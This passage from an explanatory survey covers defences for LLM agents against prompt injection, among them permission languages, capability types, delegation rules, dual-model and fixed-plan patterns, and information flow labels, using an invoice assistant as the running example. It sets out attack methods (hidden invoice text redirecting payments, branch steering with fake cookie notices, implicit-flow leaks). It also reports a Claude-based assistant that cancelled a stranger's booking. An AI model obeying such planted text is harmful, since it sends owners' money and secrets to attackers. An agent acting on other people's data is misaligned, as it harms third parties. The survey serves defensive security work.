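Rules in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) consist of a trigger, some conditions and a response. In the paper's main example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The response can also be to stop the agent, to carry out a preset action, or to have the model reconsider, which puts the model back in the trusted base.

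Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec against risky instructions instead of prompt injections. They gave a coding agent 750 such instructions and report that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code runs. The rules also caught harmless code. After review, the researchers let 58 of 333 flagged programs run. With a household robot agent, the rules prevented all harm in ten categories of hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

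The researchers had written these rules from descriptions of the same risks they were testing, so the results show that AgentSpec can express such rules, but not how well it would do against risks that nobody had described. In a fairer test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the coding agent after seeing a tenth of the cases, and those rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the rest.

**AC4A** attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. A permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form a tree, so permission for a year covers its months. For each call, the application reports which resources the call needs, and AC4A allows the call only if the permissions the user has granted cover them all. For agents that use a browser, AC4A hides the parts of a page they have no permission to see. The owner could protect the contracts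 once, whereas in Progent she would have to restrict the mail tool, the file-sharing tool and any other route separately.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a flight booking but report no rates of attack success or task completion. Their agent could read the calendar for June but not July, and could book a flight only after the user had granted permission for that flight. AC4A then withheld the credit card details until the user allowed access to those too. AC4A can't yet limit amounts directly, so a developer would have to define "checkout under 200 dollars" as a separate resource.

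**Cedar** is a general language for permissions that Amazon also uses for agents. A policy specifies who may perform which action on which resource, and under what conditions. Brooker's sample policy lets one agent process refunds below 500. He gives no figures for attacks or completed tasks. Cedar's main advantage is that software can analyse its policies exactly. According to *Cedar* (2024), this analysis can check, for example, that a tidied-up set of policies still grants the same permissions.

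*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error during evaluation. Suppose the owner writes one policy that permits payments and another that forbids those over 5,000 euros, and a request arrives with no amount. The second policy produces an error, so Cedar ignores it and allows the payment. If the owner instead makes the limit a condition in the policy that permits payments, the same error causes Cedar to refuse the request.

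The supplier rule would look roughly like this in the four languages:

| Language | Supplier rule | What happens to an action that no rule covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progent | Allow the payment tool if the account is on this list | The layer refuses it |
| AgentSpec | Before a payment, if the account is not in the register, stop | It runs |
| AC4A | Grant "create payment" for supplier 17 | For tools, this depends on the application; on web pages, unlisted elements stay visible |
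| Cedar | Permit this agent to use the payment tool if the account is on this list | The layer refuses it |

AgentSpec's default is the opposite of the one Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, so if the owner forgets to restrict a dangerous tool, the assistant can use it.

The daily limit also requires a running total. AgentSpec's conditions can depend on what the agent has done so far. Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so the layer has to keep the total and supply it with each request. Progent's conditions cover only the arguments of the current call, but the layer could lower the limit in the rule after each payment. Once the assistant has paid 3,200 euros, for example, the rule would allow at most 1,800 more. Lowering the limit takes effect automatically because it narrows the agent's permissions, but resetting it at midnight expands them and therefore needs approval.

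### Checking code before it runs

Some agents write short programs that call several tools instead of requesting one call at a time. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent write these programs in Scala, whose compiler can check which capabilities each piece of code uses. A program that uses a capability the agent doesn't have fails to compile, so none of it runs.

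The compiler does this through types, which describe what kind of value an expression has. A function that turns one text into another and can also write to the file f has the type

String ->{f} String.

The braces list the capabilities the function can use. A function with the type `String -> String` uses none and is called *pure*. It can compute a result but can't write to a file, send a message or pay anyone.

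The system keeps confidential text in a sealed container. The agent's code can apply a function to the contents only if the function is pure, and the result stays in the container. A function that extracts the price from a contract therefore compiles. If the function also writes the contract to a file, that file appears in the function's type and the compiler rejects the program.

Types can also limit how long a right lasts. For example, the agent's code can receive access to a folder for one block of statements. Returning a function that reads a file later would extend that access, but the function's type would have to mention the folder capability, which doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects this too. Nobody has to remember to revoke the access.

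Some features of full Scala, such as unchecked type conversions, can make the compiler lose track of a capability, so the agent has to use a restricted version of the language without them. The trusted base includes the compiler, the software that runs the program, and a library of about 1,000 lines.

The compiler can reject a line that adds a supplier if the assistant has read-only access to the register, but it can't check values that are known only when the program runs. The account number on the next invoice is one such value, so the payment function has to look it up in the register at run time.

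Odersky and colleagues tested the system on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 requests from a malicious user. With the secrets in containers, none reached the agent's output in any of the 131 trials, whether the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or MiniMax M2.5. Without the containers, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. The containers didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% with them and 83.3% without.

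Writing Scala didn't reduce the agents' performance much on other tasks either. On a customer-service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On a benchmark of real software bugs, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala, compared with 43.3% without it.

The types don't cover everything. Code could leak a confidential detail by taking more or less time depending on what a document contains. If the agent is allowed to start an external program, the compiler can't control what that program does, so the researchers recommend adding a sandbox.

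### Whose data the agent may act on

In 2026, an assistant running on Claude was booking a gym class for its user when it found that the booking service didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it cancelled a stranger's. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, points out that no sandbox would have prevented this, because the assistant had legitimate access to the service. Its permission to call the cancellation function wasn't limited to its user's reservations.

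CoSAI recommends that each permission specify the party, the action, the resource and any conditions, and that the system check all four at each call. Suppose the invoice firm's accounting service also holds the books of a sister company. Permission to "download invoices" would cover both companies, so the owner should grant permission to download only this firm's invoices.

This is easy to check if the company's name is an argument of the call. If the only argument is an invoice number, the layer has to look up which company the invoice belongs to. AC4A relies on the application for this information and can't verify it. If a calendar application reports that a call needs only January when it reads up to the middle of February, AC4A lets the agent read two weeks that the user never allowed.

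### Passing rights to other agents

The assistant might use one agent to read attachments and another to prepare payments. CoSAI's rule is that no agent may receive broader rights than the agent that delegates to it. If a service can't express the narrower right, it should refuse the request. With R₀ for the assistant's rights, R₁ for those of the agent it calls, and R₂ for those of the next agent in the chain, the rule requires

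R₀ ⊇ R₁ ⊇ R₂.

However long the chain becomes, the last agent can then do only what is within R₀, which the owner has already approved. If rights could grow along the chain, the confused deputy problem would return, because an assistant that may not change the supplier register could ask an agent that may to do it.

Equal rights would satisfy this rule, but each agent should usually get fewer. The attachment reader is the agent most exposed to hostile text, and it doesn't need to pay anyone. Without payment rights, it can't send money even if an attacker takes it over, though it can still misreport an invoice's contents to the assistant.

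The rule compares each agent only with the one before it, so it allows two agents to each receive the assistant's full daily limit, even though together they could exceed it. They need either a shared total or separate shares, such as 3,000 and 2,000 euros.

According to Odersky and colleagues, a compiler could enforce the rule by rejecting code that exceeds the rights its sub-agent received, though they haven't evaluated this with several agents. Shi and colleagues placed a single layer around a coordinator and six specialist agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. A shared layer is simpler, but every agent inside it has the same rights, so the attachment reader could make payments too.

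### The invoice assistant's policy

A policy for the invoice assistant could look like this (who should write and approve it is a separate question):

```
allow read_mail
allow read_file      if folder is "invoices"
allow read_register
allow send_mail      if recipient is the bookkeeper
                        or a registered supplier
allow pay            if account is in the register
                        and amount > 0
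                        and paid_today + amount <= 5000
                        and this invoice is not yet paid
refuse everything else
```

The layer keeps the running total and the list of paid invoices itself, and updates both in the same uninterrupted step as the check.

Suppose supplier 17 is owed 400 euros, and its invoice contains the hidden text about a new bank account. These are some requests that the assistant might make as a result:

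| Request | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enter the new account in the register | Refuse | No rule allows changes to the register |
| Pay 400 euros to the new account | Refuse | The account is not in the register |
| Open the contract in order to forward it | Refuse | The contract is not in the invoices folder |
| Pay 400 euros to the registered account | Allow | All four conditions hold |
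| Pay 4,000 euros to the registered account instead | Allow | All four conditions hold |

The policy blocks the payment to the new payee even if the model follows the hidden text completely, but it doesn't block the wrong amount in the last row. The supplier may have added a zero by mistake or on purpose, or the model may have misread the invoice. In each case the layer receives a valid account and an amount within the daily limit, and the policy contains no record of what the firm owes.

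Other systems of this kind have the same limitation. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the rights the task requires, and Ma and Schmid don't claim that every permitted action is what the user wanted.

The owner can reduce the possible loss by granting narrower rights. If supplier 17 has never charged more than 600 euros, she could set that as its limit per invoice. The assistant could then overpay this invoice by at most 200 euros instead of 4,600. But the layer would also block the supplier's first genuine bill for 700 euros, and someone would have to decide whether to raise the limit.

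## Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Permissions limit what a hijacked assistant can do, but they don't prevent the hijacking. In the current invoice assistant, the model that reads a stranger's invoice also chooses the next tool request, so hidden text in the invoice can make the assistant use any of its permissions. Another design prevents any model that has read the invoice from choosing the next tool request.

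### Why marking the text is not enough

A language model receives the owner's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of the invoice as a single stream of text, and any part of it can influence the output. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their command and the text from the form to the database separately, but a language model has no separate input for data.

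*Spotlighting* marks untrusted text, for example by re-encoding it, and instructs the model to ignore any instructions in the marked part. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves with a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof) that no such marking can protect against every possible model. Suppose the marking turns each text x into m(x) and never turns two different texts into the same one. Then for any model that follows instructions in x, there is another that undoes the marking on m(x) and follows them in the same way. An agent is secure if its model never follows instructions in marked text, but the surrounding software can't check that a given model behaves like this. Dongol also cites experiments in which attackers got past twelve recent defences, including spotlighting, by adapting to each one.

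### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Simon Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A *privileged model* receives the user's request and can issue tool calls, but never sees text that an outsider may have written. A *quarantined model* reads that text and has no tools. A *controller*, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

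In Willison's example, the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it in a variable called $VAR1.
3. The controller does so without showing the email to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1 from the quarantined model.
5. The controller replaces the variable's name with the email's text and runs the quarantined model.
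6. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
7. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete all the user's mail. The quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but the most it can do is write a bad summary. The privileged model could delete the mail, but it never receives the instruction.

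Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort an email into "invoice", "reminder" or "other", the controller can check that the answer is one of those three words and pass it on. Free text has to stay in a variable, even after several models have processed it, because each model's output could carry the attack to the next.

Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets a stranger's text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also depends on users never pasting in hostile text themselves. An attacker can still use hidden text to trick the user, who reads the summary. For example, the summary might contain a block of scrambled text that is really the user's private mail, with a suggestion to paste it into a website to get a funny picture.

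### Five other patterns

The dual-model pattern is one of six that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe. The common principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The researchers think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern deliberately gives up some tasks. These are the other five:

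| Pattern | How it works | What it guarantees | What it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results | Text in the results cannot influence the model | Requests the developers did not foresee; tasks in which the model must read a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Text that the agent reads later cannot add a call | Tasks in which the choice of a call depends on an earlier result |
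| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no; a further step combines the answers | A hostile document affects only its own answer | Tasks that need free text from the documents, or a comparison between them |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, and ordinary software runs it | Untrusted text cannot change the program | Tasks whose steps nobody can write down in advance |
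| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before a model writes the answer | The wording of the request cannot influence how the model writes the answer | Answers that depend on details of that wording |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that looks for this month's invoices in a folder and emails them to the accounting department. One model per file checks whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file sent to accounting, but could have done the same with a real invoice.

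Context minimisation is for cases where the user is the attacker, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount. The system turns the customer's message into a database query and then deletes the message, so the model writes its reply from the query's results.

Plan-then-execute protects less when the tools are very general. Suppose a file assistant commits to using only a search command and a move command. Hidden text could still lead it to search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive without departing from the plan. The pattern also makes some agents less useful. A database assistant that can't read the results of its query can't judge whether they answer the user's question.

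The plan also has to be carried out by something other than the model. Dongol considers agents in which ordinary software runs the plan, but the model may make a tool call of its own while, for example, summarising an email. He proves that if the enforcement layer permanently withdraws every tool that hidden text could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, an attacker can learn nothing more than he could from the same plan run with a model that ignores hidden text. The proof covers only injections that consist of a single call. If the agent reads a stranger's email, then a secret, and only then loses the mail tool, hidden text in the email can make it send the secret out first. But an agent that loses the mail tool as soon as it reads the email can't reply to it.

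Tool descriptions can be malicious too, and a planner normally reads them before it writes the plan. *SPA* (2026) describes ACE, a system that deals with this by planning with *abstract tools*, which it derives from the user's request alone. A later stage matches each abstract tool to an installed one.

### The invoice assistant with a fixed plan

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to pay the invoice that arrived this morning and tell the bookkeeper. A privileged model might write this program before any model reads the invoice:

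```
mail     = read_mail("this morning's invoice")
supplier = quarantined("Which supplier number is this?", mail)
amount   = quarantined("What is the total in euros?", mail)
account  = look_up(register, supplier)
pay(account, amount)
send_mail(bookkeeper, "Paid", supplier, amount)
```

The hidden text can no longer get the contract forwarded, because the program has no step that opens the contract and none that emails it to an outside address. The new bank account has no effect either, because the program takes the account number from the register. If the planner had made the program read the account number from the invoice, the attacker could have supplied their own, and only the payment policy would have stopped them.

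The amount comes from the invoice, so if the hidden text leads the quarantined model to answer 4,000 instead of 400, the program pays 4,000 euros. The hidden text could also change the supplier number and send the money to a different registered supplier.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) distinguishes two properties. *Control flow integrity* means that the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. *Data flow security* means that untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values the conditions depend on. The dual-model pattern provides control flow integrity but not data flow security.

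A wrong value can also leak secrets. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan reads a user's private notes and a stranger's email, has the quarantined model draft a reply from both, and sends it to the stranger. Hidden text in the email can make the model copy the notes into the reply, even though every call is in the plan. The invoice firm would have the same problem if the quarantined model could read one supplier's contract while answering another supplier's question. Labels that mark data as private can prevent this leak, but in Dongol's example they also block the legitimate reply.

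*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimates how many attacks a fixed plan stops without further checks. It examines the banking part of the AgentDojo benchmark, which pairs 16 tasks with 9 attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a call or a file that would never appear in a plan for the task, such as a payment when the user only wants a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan may already contain every call and file the attack needs. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of protection against wrong values, because a fixed plan alone stops the attack in about two thirds of the pairs.

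Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL, a leading code-then-execute system, on these tasks. With its data-flow policies off, leaving mainly the fixed plan, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5 when there were no attacks, and five of 622 attacks succeeded. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the tasks with either model. Because there were only 16 tasks, the margins of error exceed ±20 percentage points. Still, the drop suggests that controlling the values reduces task completion far more than controlling the plan does, at least on this benchmark.

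### When the next step depends on the document

The morning's mail might contain a payment reminder or a credit note instead of an invoice, and each needs different treatment. The planner can write three branches in advance and have the quarantined model choose one of three words, one for each branch. Hidden text may then make the model choose the wrong branch, but it can't add a new one.

Foerster and colleagues tried this approach on agents that use a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, where nearly every step depends on what is on the screen. Their system builds on CaMeL, which two of them had also worked on. The planner writes the whole program without seeing the screen. At each stage the program uses a quarantined model to check what is on the screen, such as a cookie notice, and follows the matching branch. For AgentDojo's tasks, which use text-based tools, the average plan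 had about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. Plans for computer use had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of a plan never ran.

An unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the test tasks. With the fixed plan, it solved 31 of those (28%) at the first attempt. Foerster and colleagues emphasise a higher figure, 57%, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt. It would also be a poor guide for the invoice firm, where a failed attempt might already have sent a payment.

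The quality of the planner mattered more than that of the screen-reading model. On one set of 60 tasks, three different screen-reading models all scored between 65% and 68% after five attempts. Better planners may therefore recover some of the lost tasks. Writing the whole plan at once used about twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the unprotected agent. Planning one step at a time, with the contents of variables hidden from the planner, gave similar results but used about 30 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

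Attackers can also exploit a plan's branches. Foerster and colleagues, who call this *branch steering*, put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a routine step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model for its opinion didn't reliably stop such attacks. A policy also helps little, because it would have to apply to mouse clicks.

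Branches written in advance don't work at all if the document itself contains the steps. Suppose a new supplier sends a letter explaining how to register on its ordering website, and the owner tells the assistant to follow the letter. The planner can't write down steps that it isn't allowed to read. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that users often give an agent an incomplete task and expect it to work out the rest from what it finds, so excluding such tasks removes much of what makes agents attractive.

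A planner may write a program that gets around the restriction. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs of CaMeL without policies, an attack succeeded because the planner had written a loop that read each instruction from the file and called the matching tool. The program was fixed before any model read the file, as the pattern requires, but the file's author could still choose the actions. A fixed program protects the user only as far as it limits the actions a document can trigger.

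One approach lets a document supply a particular value and nothing else. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes a system in which an error log may supply the path of the file that needs repair, once trusted code has checked the path. The same log can't choose the tool, mark the change as approved or trigger a second write. At the invoice firm, the amount could pass if it matched an open purchase order, but the words "already approved" in an invoice would have no effect. In 400 test runs on software projects, the agent completed 231 tasks safely (58%), and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised value, effect or call. The checks cover only authority, so a repair can pass all of them and still be wrong.

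Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planner can declare in its program that it will accept a certain piece of untrusted data, such as the contents of a bill. It must do this before it sees any real data. In runs without attacks, these declarations raised the number of successes from 30 to 36 out of 48 with the model Qwen3.7-plus, and from 26 to 31 with MiMo-v2.5.

When a program crashes, the planner needs the error message to repair it, but the message may contain text from a hostile document. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL censors these messages, which gives no formal guarantee. Randori's planner instead tests and repairs its program in an artificial world with invented data, and only the finished program runs on the real data.

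Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. Without the planner's declaration, the system would have blocked this attack, but it would also have blocked the payment when the file was genuine.

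## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

A fixed plan determines which tools run, but hidden text in an invoice can still change a payment from 400 euros to 4,000. To prevent this, the enforcement layer needs a record of which values came from the invoice. *Information flow control* provides this record by attaching a label to each piece of data, passing the label on to anything computed from that data, and checking the labels before an action.

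### Two labels for every value

The mathematics comes from Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Agent systems usually apply it to two labels. *Secrecy* is either public or secret, and *integrity* is either trusted or untrusted. With ⊑ for "may flow to", the permitted directions are

public ⊑ secret and trusted ⊑ untrusted.

Integrity rules keep untrusted data, such as a stranger's account number, from being treated as trusted. Treating a trusted account number with suspicion does no harm, so trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go.

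Together the two labels give four combinations. Trusted public data may flow anywhere, and data that is both untrusted and secret may flow only to places that accept both. The other two combinations lie in between, and neither may flow to the other. An ordering like this is a *lattice*, which for this purpose means that any two labels have a *join*, written ⊔, the lowest label to which both may flow. If software computes z from x and y, then

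ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ℓ(x) is the label of x. A text based on a secret, trusted contract and a public, untrusted web page is therefore secret and untrusted.

The label "secret" is often too crude. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a secrecy label can instead list the people who may read the data. When two pieces of data are combined, the join of their labels keeps only the people on both lists. If the firm and supplier 17 may read one contract, and the firm and supplier 23 may read another, only the firm may read a comparison of the two.

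With such lists, the values in the invoice example get these labels ("the firm" means the owner and the bookkeeper):

| Value | Where it comes from | Integrity | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request to pay | The owner | Trusted | Anyone |
| Invoice, including the hidden text | Outside mail | Untrusted | The firm and supplier 17 |
| Supplier number | A model's reading of the invoice | Untrusted | The firm and supplier 17 |
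| Amount | A model's reading of the invoice | Untrusted | The firm and supplier 17 |
| Supplier register | The owner | Trusted | The firm |
| Account number | The register entry for that supplier number | Untrusted | The firm |
| Contract with supplier 17 | The shared folder | Trusted | The firm and supplier 17 |

The account number is untrusted even though the register is trusted, because the invoice determined which entry the program looked up.

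### The check before an action

For each tool, the policy sets the highest label that it accepts for the decision to call the tool and for each argument. If the decision has label ℓ and the arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the layer runs the call only if

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i,

where π and πᵢ are the limits in the policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider two kinds of policy sufficient for most practical cases. A *trusted action* requires a trusted decision, and trusted values for the arguments that matter. A *permitted flow* requires that everyone who receives the data may read it.

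The owner would make payment a trusted action. The decision to pay is trusted because the planner wrote the program before any model read the invoice. The amount and the account number are untrusted, so the layer refuses to pay the 4,000 euros. It would also refuse to pay the correct 400 euros, because a label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. Someone has to accept the values before the firm can pay.

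For mail, the owner would use permitted flow. The note to the bookkeeper can go out despite its untrusted contents, because the bookkeeper may read them. The owner could let the assistant open contracts to check prices. If hidden text made a model paraphrase a contract, the paraphrase would carry the contract's label, so the layer would not send it to an outside address. The harmless message "Thank you, we will pay on Friday", which the two-state automaton blocked, can now go to supplier 17, because that supplier may read its own contract.

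### Explicit and implicit flows

The ideal behind these rules is *noninterference*. Pick an observer, such as a rival supplier, and write x ~ y if two inputs agree on everything the observer may see. A deterministic program P satisfies noninterference if, for all inputs x and y,

x ~ y ⇒ P(x) ~ P(y).

Changing a price in a contract that the rival isn't allowed to read changes nothing the rival receives. The same formula covers integrity if the observer sees only trusted data, in which case changing the invoice's text cannot change any trusted value. A monitor that follows a single run can't test this property exactly. Some label systems guarantee a version of it by also refusing some harmless runs, and others guarantee less.

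An *explicit flow* copies or computes with the data, as when a program puts the price into a mail. In an *implicit flow*, the data affects which steps the program takes. Suppose the price below is secret and everything else starts out public:

```
expensive = True
flag      = True
if price > 1000:  flag = False
if flag:          expensive = False
if expensive:     send_mail(rival, "Hello")
```

If the price is 1,200, the program sets `flag` to false, and a careful monitor labels `flag` secret because the change depended on the price. The program then skips the next assignment, so `expensive` stays true and public, and the mail goes out. If the price is 800, no mail goes out. The rival therefore learns whether the price is above 1,000, even though the mail depended only on a variable the monitor labelled public.

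Computer scientists have known this trick since the 1970s, and Garby and colleagues found that it works against CaMeL, the code-then-execute system they compared with their own agent. One remedy is to check programs before they run, when a compiler can examine the branch that a particular run would skip. Denning and Denning designed such a check in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* and considered it simple enough for most existing compilers. Another remedy, which suits agents that write code as they go, is to stop the program during the run when a branch that depends on a secret is about to change something public. In the example, the program would stop at `flag = False`.

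Implicit flows don't require code. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone asks an agent to clean up a page that mixes genuine private records with invented ones. The agent reveals which records are genuine by refusing to delete them. On an agent with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack had a leak rate of 34.7% against a defence in which a model looks for privacy violations. The rate was 0% with the researchers' own system, FlowSeal, which labels records by owner and uses a check outside the model's conversation on every attempt to write or share. FlowSeal still needs a model to judge whether an output reveals a protected record, so that model is part of its trusted base. The paper's threat model also excludes prompt injection.

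### Why labels only rise

When ordinary software adds two numbers, the sum depends on those two numbers, but nobody can tell which messages in a fifty-message conversation shaped a model's reply. Costa and colleagues therefore label the reply with the join of all the labels in the conversation. The reply then becomes part of the conversation, so the conversation's label can rise but never fall.

Once a stranger's mail enters the conversation, every later decision in it is untrusted, and the assistant can't pay anyone until it starts afresh. This is called *label creep*. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that an agent can't clear such a block by reading more, however trustworthy the material. They also show that the label can tighten only a limited number of times. With ten possible readers and two levels of trust, the limit is eleven, but by then there may be no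 permitted readers left.

Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the percentages of tasks completed without attacks:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

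The checks did little harm to the travel tasks, because many of the tools those tasks use are allowed to run after untrusted data has been read, as long as no data reaches the wrong people.

A less strict method estimates which messages influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from only those messages. The new reply can carry a lower label, though the choice of messages may depend on the ones left out.

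### Hiding values from the planner

FIDES, in the last row of the table, was built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft. It follows the dual-model pattern but hides a value only if reading it would raise the label of the planner's conversation. If an email has a trusted date and an untrusted body, the planner receives the date and a variable name in place of the body. It can pass that variable to a tool, and the layer checks the label of the contents before the call. A trusted decision can therefore send a message containing untrusted text, if the policy allows that for the tool.

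Sometimes the planner needs information about a hidden value, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can have an isolated model answer in a fixed form and record that form in the answer's label. A yes or no carries at most one bit, a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, and free text has no such limit. A policy could then let an untrusted yes or no influence a payment while refusing untrusted text.

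A system that limits the size of each answer also needs to limit the number of answers. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can encode any whole number from 0 to 8,191. If a planner finds the amount by repeatedly asking whether it is above some figure, the invoice can determine any payment within the daily limit, even though no single answer exceeds one bit. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

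In those tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The security therefore came from the checks, and the hiding recovered some of the usefulness lost to them. On average, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent under the same kind of checks, and 16 points higher when both used OpenAI's o1 model. With GPT-4o, FIDES still averaged 50% across the four groups, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent without checks.

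Some of the failures were intended, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, which the policy forbids. One task succeeded by luck. The user had asked for a password change if any transaction looked suspicious. The transaction descriptions were hidden, so the planner judged by the amounts alone, found a large payment suspicious and changed the password. This broke no rule because the planner had read only trusted data.

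FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Along any given sequence of steps, secret data doesn't affect what reaches public places. The agent's choice of sequence may still depend on a secret, so an observer can learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this because they think full noninterference would effectively ban almost every public action after a secret read. Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

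### Working in a copy of the conversation

An agent can also keep the main conversation's label low by doing the risky reading in a temporary copy of the conversation. Garby and colleagues' agent runs on LLMbda, a small programming language they designed, which has two commands for this. `fork` does a piece of work in a temporary copy and then discards the copy, and `clear` empties a conversation. A program can fork, clear the copy and have a model read the invoice there. The answer comes back with its untrusted label, but the main conversation is unchanged. Developers can therefore write the dual-model pattern in a few lines instead of building it into the system's architecture.

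APPA, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues, lets existing agents read untrusted data in a child branch. The child starts with the parent's conversation and label, because with a fresh label it could pass on secrets that the parent had already read. Before the child reads anything untrusted, the parent fixes the form of the answer, which can be a number within a range or one item from a list, for example, but not free text.

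A hijacked child can return a false answer that fits the form. For example, it can return either 400 or 4,000 if both are acceptable amounts. Whoever deploys APPA has to decide whether to treat such answers as trusted. Discarding a branch doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

Some tools read and send data in a single call. In one test scenario, a tool opens a confidential ledger and mails it out. If APPA checked only the conversation's label before the call, it would find nothing secret and allow it. APPA therefore adds the expected label of the tool's result to the conversation's label before deciding whether to allow the call. When the result arrives, APPA checks its actual label before the model can read it.

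### Endorsing the amount

To pay the invoice, the firm still needs an amount from the supplier, so at some point it must accept untrusted data as trusted. This is called *endorsement*. The counterpart for secrecy is *declassification*, which releases secret data to people who otherwise couldn't read it. Both are deliberate exceptions to noninterference.

Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, built a successor called Prudentia. Its planner receives the labels and the policies, so it can avoid steps that would lead to a refusal. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If a harmless email lists ten tasks that each need a trusted decision, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. Prudentia has no similar command for declassification, because whether to release a secret depends too much on the occasion. The user approves each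 call that would release one.

The researchers argue that the usual comparisons are unfair to label checks. A protected agent has to finish its task alone, while the unprotected agent in the same table takes actions for which real products often require a person's approval. They therefore counted how many tasks each agent completed without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, the results were:

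| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%, but Prudentia needed about half as many approvals (19.2 in total, against 36.8). On a set of simple web tasks, such as upvoting a post, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, because the next step never depended on what strangers had written. No people took part in these tests, and the figures assume that a person would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack.

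At the invoice firm, it matters what the owner endorses. If she endorses the whole invoice, she also endorses the hidden text, which she can't see, and the planner may then read it as trusted. She should endorse only the values that the payment needs. The payment would then go like this:

1. The program asks to pay 4,000 euros to the account of supplier 17. The layer refuses because the amount and the account number are untrusted.
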